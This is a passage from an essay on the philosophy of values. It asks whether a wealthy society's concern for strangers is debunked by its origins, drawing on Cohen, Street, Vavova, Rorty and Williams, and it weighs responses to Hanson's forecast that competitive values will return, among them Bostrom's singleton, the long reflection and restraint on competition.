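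Cohen uses his own history to argue that people would not escape this problem by giving up religion and politics and sticking to technical matters. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, from synthetic ones, whose truth depends on something more. He later worked hard at the arguments of W. V. Quine, the leading philosopher at Harvard, who rejected the distinction, and decided that they were bad. But he noticed that most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine. He found it hard to believe that clear thinking had led each group separately to its own teachers' view.

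A reviewer in New Left Review called the charge of irrationality "rather strained", because few people will condemn their own beliefs just because a case they haven't heard might be equally strong. That is fair when the rival case is only a possibility, but Cohen had read Quine and so already knew one. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay that shares the lecture's title, Boot recalls the French essayist Montaigne's older advice to suspend judgement on seeing how many rival beliefs there are and how much upbringing decides between them. A person can do that about the Trinity, but it is harder to do about the nurse's money, because she will either send it or keep it.

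To apply Cohen's test to the nurse, we can imagine that she has a twin on a Norwegian farm in 1700 whose charity stops at the edge of the parish. Part of the difference between them is one of knowledge, as it is between a round-earther and a flat-earther. The nurse knows that mosquitoes carry malaria, that a net costs a few dollars and that parents in Malawi grieve as parents in Norway do, while her twin knows none of this. If the twin learned all of it and still said that Malawi was no concern of hers, the remaining difference would be one of values, and the nurse might not be able to show that her grounds were better. A twin in Hanson's distant future would be harder to answer, since she would know everything the nurse knows and much more. But on Hanson's account, she would be indifferent to strangers because the people who cared about them had left fewer successors, not because of her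 additional knowledge.

### Street's boat

Cohen's puzzle arises when people's upbringings differ, whereas the philosopher Sharon Street raises a worry about something nearly all humans share. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues that natural selection has had an enormous indirect influence on what we value, by giving our ancestors basic tendencies such as feeling that a threat to their young calls for a response. She accepts that culture and reasoning have mattered too. But if we had evolved like lions, males might often feel that they should kill another male's young, and our considered moral judgements would probably be very different.

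Street argues against realism about every kind of value, including moral value. Realists believe that some truths about value would hold whatever people concluded, even after careful reflection. They have to explain how natural selection relates to those truths, and Street thinks neither possible answer works.

One answer is that selection has no relation to the truth about value. In that case, selection could have given us true values only by luck, so most of our judgements about value are probably wrong. The realist may hope to correct them by reasoning. Street replies that we can only test some of our values against others, so if selection has distorted nearly all of them, we will be judging distorted values by other distorted values.

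The other answer is that selection tracked the truth, because ancestors who saw what was really good did better. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, our ancestors came to judge that they should help those who had helped them because this judgement led them to act in ways that left more descendants. It linked a situation to a useful response, much as a Venus flytrap links the touch of an insect to snapping shut. Adding that the judgement was also true does not help explain why it spread.

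*Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune 2011) replies that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had. It argues that if a certain claim about value is true, such as that pain is usually bad, realists can accept one horn, and if the claim is false, they can accept the other. Someone confident that pain is usually bad might conclude that selection gave us the right attitude by making us dislike it, even though selection did not favor attitudes for being correct. Street would say that this confidence is what the dilemma calls into doubt.

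Street finds it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken, and she gives up realism to avoid that conclusion, so she is not urging us to trust our values less, as readers sometimes suppose. On one kind of view she allows, what a person has reason to do depends on which judgements that person would keep in reflective equilibrium. Selection and upbringing supply the judgements a person starts from. It does no harm that these processes were not aimed at independent truths about value, because on this view there are none. An antirealist of this sort can accept everything Hanson says about the origin of the nurse's concern for strangers, and will ask only whether the nurse would keep that concern after thinking it through alongside everything else she values.

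### When an origin is evidence of error

Realists, and anyone else who thinks people can make real mistakes about values, need another reply. Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes what causes a belief from what justifies it. His memory that a friend's baby is named Owen both explains and supports his belief that the baby is a boy. "You only think that because you went to Oxford" explains a belief without supporting it, but it doesn't show that the believer lacks other support. White argues that any sceptical force in such remarks comes from somewhere else, chiefly from disagreement. If he is right, wealth's influence on the nurse's values is not in itself a reason to doubt them. The only challenge to them is that many thoughtful people in other centuries would have disagreed with her.

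Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks the worry about where a belief came from is separate from disagreement. If a dictator brainwashed everyone in a country into the same opinion, learning this should shake them even though nobody dissents. On her account, a belief's origin matters when it gives someone reason to think she has made a mistake.

She illustrates this with an imagined experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. One volunteer finds the data so convincing that she buys her grandmother a puppy. The researchers then tell her that half the volunteers saw hidden images that led them to misread the data, and that they can't reveal which half. The volunteer had always known that someone might be manipulating her, just as she might be a brain in a vat. Now she knows there is a 50 per cent chance that the researchers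 manipulated her. It would be absurd for her to answer, "Pets do help, and I believe they help, so luckily I must have been in the other half."

Vavova's principle is that people must reduce their confidence to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or the arguments that led them to it. She rejects the stricter demand that people reduce their confidence unless they can independently prove themselves reliable. White worried that this demand leads to scepticism about nearly everything, and Vavova agrees, because some doubts can't be answered without relying on the beliefs in doubt. For example, if every one of Cohen's beliefs rested on the analytic/synthetic distinction, he would have nothing left with which to judge whether he was wrong about it, so her own principle would not require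 him to give it up.

As things were, she thinks Cohen probably did have to become less confident. Apart from the distinction, he considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, yet one of them was turning out students who were wrong about it. He could have kept a little more confidence if he had known that Quine was a spellbinding teacher and that A. J. Ayer, his counterpart at Oxford, was a bore, because Harvard students would then have been more likely than Oxford students to be swayed by their teacher.

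Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases" between beliefs that are safe and beliefs that people should drop. In these cases, learning where a belief came from rightly worries someone but doesn't justify her in giving it up. He argues that it can still give her a practical reason, meaning a reason to do something and not simply to believe less. The nurse might look into the history of her value, or seek out intelligent people who don't share it.

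By Vavova's test, the nurse is in Cohen's position if she thinks that rich and poor societies are equally good places to think about how to treat strangers. She can keep her confidence, or increase it, if she has independent reason to believe that people judge this question better when they are safe and well fed. If plenty makes people judge it worse, she should lose some confidence.

### Whether wealth distorts judgement or frees it

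Suppose the nurse is 80 per cent sure that concern for strangers is right, before she considers that people in rich societies tend to share it. The odds are then 4 to 1 in its favour. If plenty makes people 1.5 times as likely to hold the value when it is right as when it is wrong, the odds rise to 6 to 1 and her confidence to about 86 per cent. If plenty makes them 1.5 times as likely to hold it when it is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall to about 2.7 to 1 and her confidence to about 73 per cent. These ratios are invented. Someone who doubts that values can be right in Street's realist sense can read "right" as "would survive full reflection".

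| Confidence before considering wealth | Plenty makes people 1.5 times likelier to hold the value when it is right | Plenty makes no difference | 1.5 times likelier when it is wrong | 4 times likelier when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 60% | 50% | 27% |
| 80% | 86% | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 83% |

A fairly confident person stays fairly confident if the distortion is mild. Wealth would have to be very misleading to bring the nurse down to even odds.

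But the 80 per cent may already rely on how strongly she feels. Perhaps arguments alone would leave her at 50 per cent, and she reached 80 by treating her feeling as four times as likely if the value is right as if it is wrong. If she then learns that anyone who grew up in Norway would feel the same either way, the feeling is not evidence and she should go back to 50. If the feeling is still twice as likely when the value is right, she should be at about 67. Debunking the feeling can remove at most the confidence it added. It doesn't weaken her argument that dying of malaria is as bad for a child in Malawi as for one in Oslo.

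So the answer depends on how wealth affects judgement, and she has to find this out without assuming that her own values are right. Hanson's point that wealth protects people from their mistakes gives only weak grounds for suspicion, since the mistakes that poverty once made dangerous were mostly about surviving and raising children, not about how to treat strangers.

Convenience is a better warning sign, because people everywhere tend to believe what suits them. Among modern values, it counts more against a rich man's conclusion that leisure is the point of life than against the nurse's practice of giving away a tenth of her pay, though that is a smaller sacrifice for her than it would have been for the farmer. Many older values look much worse by this test. It suited landlords to believe that God wanted tenants to obey, and it suited slave owners to believe that slaves were better off with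 masters.

Fear and hunger can distort judgement too. According to Buchanan and Powell's theory, signs of threat trigger hostility to outsiders. This response is probably too easily triggered, because an ancestor who wrongly feared a stranger lost a chance to trade, while one who wrongly trusted a raider might lose his life. If so, frightened people will tend to overrate the danger from foreigners. This argument assumes only that the response evolved to err on one side, not that tolerance is right. As for hunger, Mani and colleagues found in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013) that the same Indian sugar-cane farmers reasoned worse before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it. Attempts to replicate studies of scarcity have often failed, so the nurse shouldn't rely heavily on this finding.

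On balance, we seem to have more independent reason to distrust what frightened, dependent people think about outsiders than what safe people think about them. Safe people can make the opposite mistake and miss a real danger, but news of an attack would quickly correct that factual error. For concern about strangers, a ratio somewhat in favour of wealth looks reasonable. The calculation hardly applies to a couple's wish for a small family and quiet evenings, because they aren't claiming anything that could be mistaken. Learning that their great-grandparents were too poor to have quiet evenings doesn't make the evenings less pleasant for them.

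### Two explanations for the spread of liberal values

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the history of the last few centuries supports the favourable view of modern judgement. Societies with very different traditions have moved in the same broad direction, towards treating people as equals and away from slavery, torture and the subjection of women. He argues that the best explanation is that people have come to recognise these liberal values as objectively correct. Similarly, we think scientists in different countries converge because they are studying the same world.

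Nathan Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, explains the same trend toward liberal values without appealing to moral facts. Many people adopt these values because they stand to gain from them. Prosperous societies also become better at suppressing violence and make it easier for people to empathise with others, which encourages liberalism. Cofnas doesn't think empathy tracks moral truth either, because it evolved for other reasons. He concludes that convergence on liberal values supports neither realism nor antirealism.

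If people discovered that liberal values are correct, we would expect those values to outlast prosperity, as knowledge that the earth goes round the sun has outlasted many depressions. We would expect them to fade with prosperity if prosperity produced them. The record is mixed. The change in Russians' survey answers after the Soviet collapse fits Cofnas's view. The abolition of slavery lasted through the Depression of the 1930s in countries that had adopted it long before, which fits Huemer's view better, but in the same decade Germany and the Soviet Union put large numbers of prisoners to forced labour. Huemer could also say that people need some security to notice moral facts, as astronomers need a dark sky. But that would reconcile his view with almost any evidence, which would make it harder to test.

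Cofnas's argument is weaker when he treats self-interest as though it always led away from the truth. A serf who wants freedom for his own sake is still right that he should be free. If morality has something to do with everyone's interests, then giving more people a say over the rules will tend to improve those rules, even when each person speaks only for himself. Cofnas comes close to this idea in his account of early humans. He thinks majority coalitions in early bands deliberately designed rules to protect people's autonomy and promote the common good, and he grants that this process could have tracked moral truth, although he argues that it probably didn't.

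The nurse can't settle the dispute between Huemer and Cofnas, but she may not need to. Both think safety and prosperity make it easier to see suffering from the sufferer's point of view, so she only has to decide whether people who see it that way have noticed something others miss or are overlooking something themselves.

### Debunking adaptive values

If the nurse lost faith in her values, she would have no more reason to trust the adaptive ones Hanson expects to return, because selection would favour those whether they were right or wrong. Street's explanation also fits the adaptive values better than it fits the nurse's concern for Malawi. Street's examples of judgements that selection favoured include that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that we should return favours, and that we should shun or punish those who harm us. Much the same values would survive strong competition.

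Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have gone further and argued that debunking favours the nurse. They accept that evolution explains and so discredits most of our common moral beliefs, including special duties to kin. But they see no evolutionary explanation for the principle that we should promote the good of all sentient beings impartially, and conclude that reason must have led people to it. Cofnas answers that every evolutionary explanation of a moral belief is at best a speculative story about how it *might* have arisen, and he offers such a story for impartial concern too. If these stories are enough to discredit duties to kin, he says, they also discredit impartial concern. If they aren't enough, none of these beliefs is discredited.

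Either way, the origin of its values alone doesn't give either side an advantage. A debunker who wants the nurse to give up her donation on these grounds should also give up his special concern for his daughter, and almost nobody who argues this way is willing to do that. This suggests that people who debunk one set of values usually favor another set that they never test in the same way. A member of some future, strictly adaptive society would also face Cohen's problem, since he could imagine a twin who had grown up in Oslo in the 2020s and cared about malaria.

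If the nurse concluded that she should trust nothing, she would also have to drop the idea that people should give up ill-founded beliefs, since that is also a value with a history. Doubting everything gives her no reason to move in any particular direction.

### Standing by values known to be contingent

So far the nurse has treated her concern for strangers as something that could be right or wrong. People who think no value is true or false can't suspect her of being wrong about values, but they may still wonder why anyone should stay loyal, sometimes at great personal sacrifice, to what amounts to a habit of her time.

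Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, considered almost exactly this case in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He valued the freedom to choose one's own ends without claiming that they are valid for ever. He granted that this ideal might be only the late product of a declining capitalist civilisation, unknown to earlier ages and hardly intelligible to later ones, but he didn't think scepticism followed. "Principles are not less sacred because their duration cannot be guaranteed," he said, and he thought the wish for a guarantee might be a longing for the certainties of childhood. He agreed with the economist Joseph Schumpeter that a civilised person knows her convictions are only relatively valid and still stands up for them. Berlin later described the great human values as objective, though many and in conflict, but people who don't see them as objective can accept his argument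 too.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty defended the same attitude on more radical grounds in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). He held that people can think a belief worth dying for while knowing that nothing deeper than historical accident caused them to hold it. He called people who live this way "liberal ironists". They hate cruelty more than anything, but they don't expect to find a justification for this that would convince every rational being.

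Responding to Berlin, the political theorist Michael Sandel asked why anyone should stand unflinchingly for convictions that are only relatively valid. Rorty replied that Sandel was assuming some convictions are valid in a stronger way, independently of any human language or history. If none are, calling a conviction "relatively valid" isn't a criticism, because no conviction could be more than that. A man who learns that he would have loved a different woman as his mother if the hospital had mixed up the cots doesn't love his mother any less.

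The comparison with a mother helps only up to a point, because the man doesn't insist that everyone else love his mother, whereas liberals do insist that other people stop torturing prisoners. A liberal can reply that she has always insisted on this because of what torture does to the prisoner, and that her culture only helped her to see this as a reason.

A more serious objection is that anyone can take Rorty's stance. An officer who fights to preserve slavery may also know that he would think differently if he had grown up elsewhere, and still stand firm. Rorty accepts that no neutral argument would defeat the officer. A liberal can only describe the slaves' lives so vividly that the officer comes to see them differently, or else oppose him. In practice that may be most of what anyone does, and the officer will often hold factual beliefs about slaves that he would have to give up. But without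 a neutral argument, Rorty has shown only that loyalty to a contingent value is allowed, and hasn't given anyone a reason to choose the nurse's values over the officer's.

Irony may also be hard to pass on. Rorty admitted that he couldn't imagine a culture that raised its young people to constantly doubt their own upbringing, and he thought irony should stay mostly private. A society of liberal ironists would then depend on many citizens and nearly all children not being ironists, which is awkward for a view that hopes to do without illusions.

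### Reasons from inside a value

Morris describes values from the outside, as tools that help societies use the energy they have. Christine Korsgaard replies that values can do this only if the people who hold them believe they are really right. A serf may obey his lord because he thinks God has set some men over others. If he came to think that hierarchy merely suits an economy of ploughs and oxen, he would understand why lords want him to obey but lose his own reason for obeying.

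This could seem to support the debunker, since some values may not survive an honest account of their function, but it supports other values. The nurse can accept that prosperity made her value common and still have her original reason, that children will die without the nets. That reason was never about prosperity, so the explanation doesn't undermine it. Korsgaard also suggests that people have some capacity to recognise real moral values, though it is fragile and ideology easily distorts it. On that view, we don't need to treat each era's values as equally sound, and a society in which landowners also control the church and the courts is an obvious place to look for distortion.

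The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that learning the history of a value can sometimes strengthen it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he imagines a small society whose members need to pool what they know. A woman on a hill can see a lion that the people in the valley can't, and they depend on her to look carefully and report sincerely. If people treated honesty as merely useful, they would lie whenever lying was more useful, and nobody could rely on anyone. So the society can pool its knowledge only if people value honesty for its own sake. Someone who learns this can fully explain why we value honesty, yet has no reason to value it less. She may value it more, because she now understands what it protects.

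Williams contrasted histories of this kind with those of Nietzsche, who traced Christian humility to the resentment of the weak. A believer who accepts that account can't easily go on admiring humility, because people who value humility condemn resentment. Learning a value's history weakens people's loyalty to it when the history includes a motive or method they would themselves reject.

Williams also disagreed with Rorty about irony. He thought that to be ironic about our convictions, we must still be disappointed that we didn't choose them as pure intelligences, from among all possible outlooks. Nobody has ever been in that position, and once we fully accept this, the fact that our outlook came from history is no longer a reason to keep our distance from it. But like Hanson, Williams didn't think that liberal ideas had won a debate whose rules both sides accepted. Their opponents often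 lost power first, and liberals then wrote the account of why they deserved to lose.

Some present values will do better than others under this test. Some of the history behind concern for distant strangers strengthens it. Around 1790 large numbers of British families gave up sugar from slave plantations after reading how planters treated the people who grew it, in reports that included the memoir of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave. Wealth was part of the cause, since these families were rich enough to buy books and to do without sugar, but it worked by bringing them knowledge, which they acted on at some sacrifice.

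Other histories are less flattering. If the economists' model of Korean families is right, much of the preference for one expensively educated child comes from wanting to outdo the neighbours, and a mother who would be ashamed of that motive has a reason to reconsider. Hanson argues that charity, too, is partly a way of showing off. The nurse could check this by asking whether she would still give if nobody knew, and whether she picked the charity because it saves lives or because her colleagues admire it. If she found that she had mostly been trying to impress them, she would have a good reason to look for a more effective charity, because the children would still need the nets.

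## Choosing what to do while the conditions last

The nurse in Oslo has read the forecast, believes it, and still wants strangers' children to live. She must decide how to respond to a future in which few people will share that wish. She could accept the change and leave her successors free to differ from her. She could build concern for strangers into a way of life that also produces many descendants, support limits on the competition that would remove that concern, or spend the surplus of a rich age on things that poorer people could never afford. She can combine these options, but she can't spend the same money on more than one.

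### Leaving successors free

Acceptance is the least demanding choice, since she need only pass on wealth, knowledge and working institutions without conditions about how her heirs must live. The best argument for it is what might have happened if earlier people had imposed their values on their heirs. Norwegian farmers in 1700 would have felt as sure of their values as she does of hers. If they had been able to fix those values for good, people might still give charity only within their own parish.

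She can accept the change without endorsing it, as a mother may let her grown son join a sect she dislikes. If the returning values are bad, her successors will have to live by them.

"Free" may also be too strong a word. If competition is as strong as Hanson expects, people who choose leisure or small families are eventually replaced, and the same values come to dominate whatever most people would have preferred. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* says that the tendencies of people content to pursue their present values will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour. In his view, such people put less weight on the future than those who focus on reproduction.

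Successors who give up a value after hearing the case for it have used their freedom. The policy is failing if they say they wanted to keep the value but couldn't. Pollsters already find such a gap in many rich countries, where people have fewer children on average than they say they want. Similar gaps over leisure, honesty or charity would be a warning. If successors stopped having experiences at all, as Bostrom fears, there would be nobody to report such a gap.

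### Mixing what one loves with what lasts

In "To Love Something, Mix It With Life" (2026), Hanson argues that an aim needs people to pursue it. He therefore advises anyone who wants a thing to last to gain influence over a culture, help that culture become or stay adaptive, and build in practices that support the thing. A reader who agreed with him asked for an example.

Suppose a thousand people start a community devoted to open inquiry. Members read the community's critics, children study whatever they like, and anyone may leave. If a fraction d of the children leave, couples need to average 2 / (1 − d) children to keep the population steady, ignoring those who die young or stay childless. Couples would need about 2.4 children if 15 per cent leave, three if a third leave, and four if half leave. A community that encourages its children to read anything would probably lose at least a third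 of them.

Long schooling makes it hard to have four children. A woman who qualifies as a doctor at 27, has her first child at 28 and another every three years will have her fourth at 37. The community could help by housing families near grandparents and paying for childcare out of a common fund. A similar community already exists among religious Zionists in Israel, who average nearly four children although many go to university. But much of their motive for having large families is religious, and their faith settles some questions that the imaginary community would leave open.

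The community could also succeed and still lose the trait it was meant to protect. Suppose that couples average 3.6 children everywhere. Half the congregations stay open to outside reading and lose a third of their children, while the other half start to discourage it and lose only 15 per cent. The open half then grows by 20 per cent a generation and the closed half by 53 per cent. After five generations the closed congregations have 77 per cent of the members, and after ten they have 92 per cent. To keep pace, open couples would need nearly 4.6 children each. Inquiry therefore has to bring an advantage that makes up for the lost members. For example, open congregations might train engineers whose wages can support one more child per family.

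A founder who tracked only the community's size would miss this. As well as counting how many children the second generation has and how many of them leave, she should check whether adults who grew up in the community still change their minds after reading a critic.

Even so, we may be unable to design a culture deliberately. *How should people approach traditions?* quotes Henrich's view that cultural evolution is often much smarter than we are, and people who follow a useful custom, such as soaking cassava, often can't say why it works. A founder who copied the Amish might keep the plain clothes but drop a dull rule about lending tools that had held the community together. One of Hanson's readers added that if people could coordinate well enough to redesign their culture, they could simply coordinate to have more children. He thought the most anyone could do was build a subculture that seemed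 adaptive and hope it survived centuries of collapse and rebuilding.

This seems a little too gloomy, given the history of the Israeli kibbutzim. Their founders had children sleep in communal houses, partly to free mothers from domestic work. Parents increasingly wanted their children at home, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had given up the practice. Many of the communities survived the change, so their founders had managed to design something lasting without being able to tell which of its rules people would keep.

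It would therefore make sense to start several communities with different rules in different countries. In a related October 2026 post, "Directed Culture Trials", Hanson warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". But a trial of family customs takes at least two generations, so a founder who began at thirty would probably not live to see the result.

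The nurse could also hardly go on giving away a tenth of her salary if she had four children. She would be giving up help for children alive today in return for more helpers later.

### Restraining competition

In his 2004 paper on human evolution, Nick Bostrom argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the empty futures he described. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he explains that a singleton could carry out such a policy. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

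A singleton could be a world government, such as a democratic republic or a dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine, or a moral code whose followers favoured one another so strongly that holdouts found it worth joining. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Within a singleton, people could still pursue very different aims, as they do in a liberal state.

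Bostrom suggested that a singleton could avoid bad evolutionary paths by reshaping the "fitness function", changing which traits lead to the most successors. A government of software minds might charge so much for each new copy that copying became unprofitable, and give free running time to minds that played music, which would make playing music adaptive. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human political organization has grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and international bodies.

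Bostrom also warned about the danger of a bad singleton. When one country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and its reformers can point to a better example abroad. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks, and with good enough tools for surveillance and mind control it might last for ever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep many different societies within it to reduce this risk.

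Hanson thinks the only way to avoid the future he forecasts is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He rejects this option because he considers its drawbacks far too great. It would need a strong government across the whole civilisation, and it would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. Even before then, he expects that stasis in a changing universe would risk decay, with people clinging to legacy values while their influence declined.

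His objection is weaker against steering selection than against stopping it. A government could limit births and still let cultures compete over schools, medicine and music. But by Hanson's reasoning, selection would then favour families who were good at influencing the government. An early sign of failure would be the best-connected families repeatedly receiving larger birth quotas.

Enforcement also has to be nearly complete. If one person in 100,000 escaped a limit on births and their descendants doubled every 20 years, those descendants would equal the rest of a stable population after about 330 years. Restraint could work without a singleton if independent powers policed each other by treaty, or if defending a territory took so many fewer resources than attacking it that fast-growing neighbours didn't matter. Either condition would have to hold for as long as the danger lasted.

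Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns was a partial experiment. From the 1630s they restricted foreign contact and travel, and the country had more than two centuries of almost unbroken peace. The population stayed at roughly 30 million in the second half of that period. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* uses Japan to argue that people seek the truth less well when they no longer suffer for their errors. Its claim that the country made no great advance while it was closed is too harsh, since in 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, some forty years before Western surgeons adopted ether. But he kept his recipe secret, so few patients elsewhere benefited. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell fifteen years later.

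Some philosophers propose a "long reflection", in which humanity, once reasonably safe from extinction, would put off irreversible projects such as settling space until it had worked out what is valuable. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, collects suggested lengths that run from centuries to perhaps a million years. Some authority would have to maintain a pause that long. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* points out that people might need a global government or a single dominant power just to end the risk of nuclear war, and that creating one is the sort of decision they were supposed to postpone.

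Joe Carlsmith concluded his 2025 talk by saying that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on power-maximising values. He disliked what this could involve, such as forbidding people to create certain kinds of mind, or limiting reproduction, space settlement, military strength and technical progress. He compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. He also said that people who ask for control imagine the ideal version but may get tyranny, incompetence or something like a guild that keeps everyone else out. But he thinks completely unrestrained competition could be so bad that we should not simply let it run.

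When a listener remarked that this sounded like what liberal democracies already do to capitalism, Carlsmith replied that the true view is sometimes a bit boring. The comparison suggests narrower measures than a singleton. For example, a ban on making minds that want only to grow would not affect the Amish, the kibbutzim or most firms. Voters could judge it by ordinary standards, such as whether they can dismiss the officials who enforce it and how long those officials take to drop a rule that has failed.

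### Using the period for what only plenty allows

The nurse's gift to Malawi is already an example of this course. It requires surplus wealth and enough peace to spend it, and by making it she gives up some influence over the future that she might have had through children or campaigns. Much of the good she does doesn't depend on that future, because a child who doesn't die of malaria in 2026 has gained a life whatever people value in 2500.

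Some projects, like the eradication of smallpox, would also outlast the values behind them. The test is whether a project would stay done if everyone stopped caring about it tomorrow. Medieval English chantries, which donors endowed so that priests would pray for their souls for ever, failed this test. A Protestant government dissolved them in 1547 and took the money. A foundation has much the same weakness if it depends on future trustees to share its founder's purpose, and the founder should suspect failure when the trustees begin to reinterpret that purpose.

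The largest of these projects are collective choices. In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson suggests that our descendants may remember how history "hung by a precarious thread" on a few choices that a fast-changing, connected world could make together. His examples are choices about global warming, rampaging robots, nuclear weapons and bioterror. He says we might do something wonderful or horrible that permanently changes our descendants' options. He also expects universal coordination to be far harder for them than for us, because they will have spread through space.

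That is a strong reason to act while we can, but Hanson also gives a reason for caution, because he thinks delusions influence the people who make these choices. Anyone who believes him should prefer lasting choices that would still look sensible if some of our convictions were wrong. Destroying stocks of a deadly virus or keeping a species alive leaves later people with more options, whatever they value. A constitution for the galaxy that nobody could amend, written by people Hanson considers deluded, would limit those options.

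The dreamtime advocates Hanson imagines make the most ambitious attempt, which is to prevent the adaptive ages altogether. The descendants he imagines write tragedies about the advocates' failure, but we can infer less about their chances from this than it may seem, because people would write such plays only in futures where the advocates lost. Where they had won, people might remember them as founders or not think about them at all. Hanson also says that the dreamtime would appeal to storytellers because its heroes "could most plausibly have changed the course of history", so he does not regard every such effort as hopeless.

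The advocates may also have asked too much. An advocate who worked only to make concern for strangers permanent would have achieved nothing if she failed. If she had spent half her effort on fighting malaria, she would still have saved people, some of whom would have gone on to have grandchildren.

### How two estimates change the choice

Which course is best depends on how likely strong competition is to return and how much of value it would destroy. An invented example shows how. Give a future that keeps everything the nurse cares about a value of 100, and assume the following:

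- Acceptance costs nothing and prevents none of the loss.
- Mixing costs 3 and saves a quarter of what competition would destroy.
- Restraint costs 10 and prevents four-fifths of the loss, but has a 10 per cent chance of producing a permanent tyranny worth nothing.
- Projects that only plenty allows cost 2 and are worth 10 if competition returns, since nobody could do them afterwards. If it doesn't return, later people could do them just as well.

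In one case, the return is 90 per cent likely but would destroy only a tenth of what matters, perhaps because our descendants would resemble contented farmers. In the other, it is 60 per cent likely but would destroy nine-tenths, perhaps because most minds would feel nothing.

| Course | Return 90% likely, destroys 10% | Return 60% likely, destroys 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the change | 91 | 46 |
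| Mix cherished traits into an adaptive package | 90 | 57 |
| Restrain competition | 79 | 71 |
| Use the period for what only plenty allows | 98 | 50 |

Restraint goes from worst in the first case to best in the second, although the return is less likely in the second. This is because its ranking depends on the expected loss, which is the chance of the return multiplied by the share destroyed. The expected loss is 9 per cent in the first case and 54 per cent in the second. On these figures, acceptance is better than mixing or restraint when the expected loss is below 12 per cent, mixing is the best of the three between 12 and 28 per cent, and restraint is best above 28 per cent. The projects are worth doing whenever the chance of the return exceeds 20 per cent, whatever share would be destroyed.

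One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought defenders were about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage in space, and so guessed that ignoring power-maximisers would lose about 20 per cent of the value of the future. That figure would favour mixing. Other readers asked what justified his confidence. Someone in the thread replied that things in space are far away and hard to reach quickly, but conceded that the most efficient structures there might not be able to dodge an attack. The risk of tyranny matters as much. If it were 30 per cent instead of 10, restraint would score 55 in the second case, slightly behind mixing.

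Someone who thinks it wrong to control other people's births may reject restraint however well it scores, and the nurse can't impose it anyway. She can vote, argue and give money, and the projects require little enough that she can combine them with any of the other courses.

If she is also unsure of both estimates, it matters which options will still be open later. People can decide to accept the change at any time. But power-maximisers would never agree to a limit on growth, so a ban on creating them is much easier to enforce before any exist. A singleton may be just as hard to undo. She therefore has reason to support the narrow ban now, with a date on which it lapses unless voters renew it, and to oppose anything that would take the vote away.
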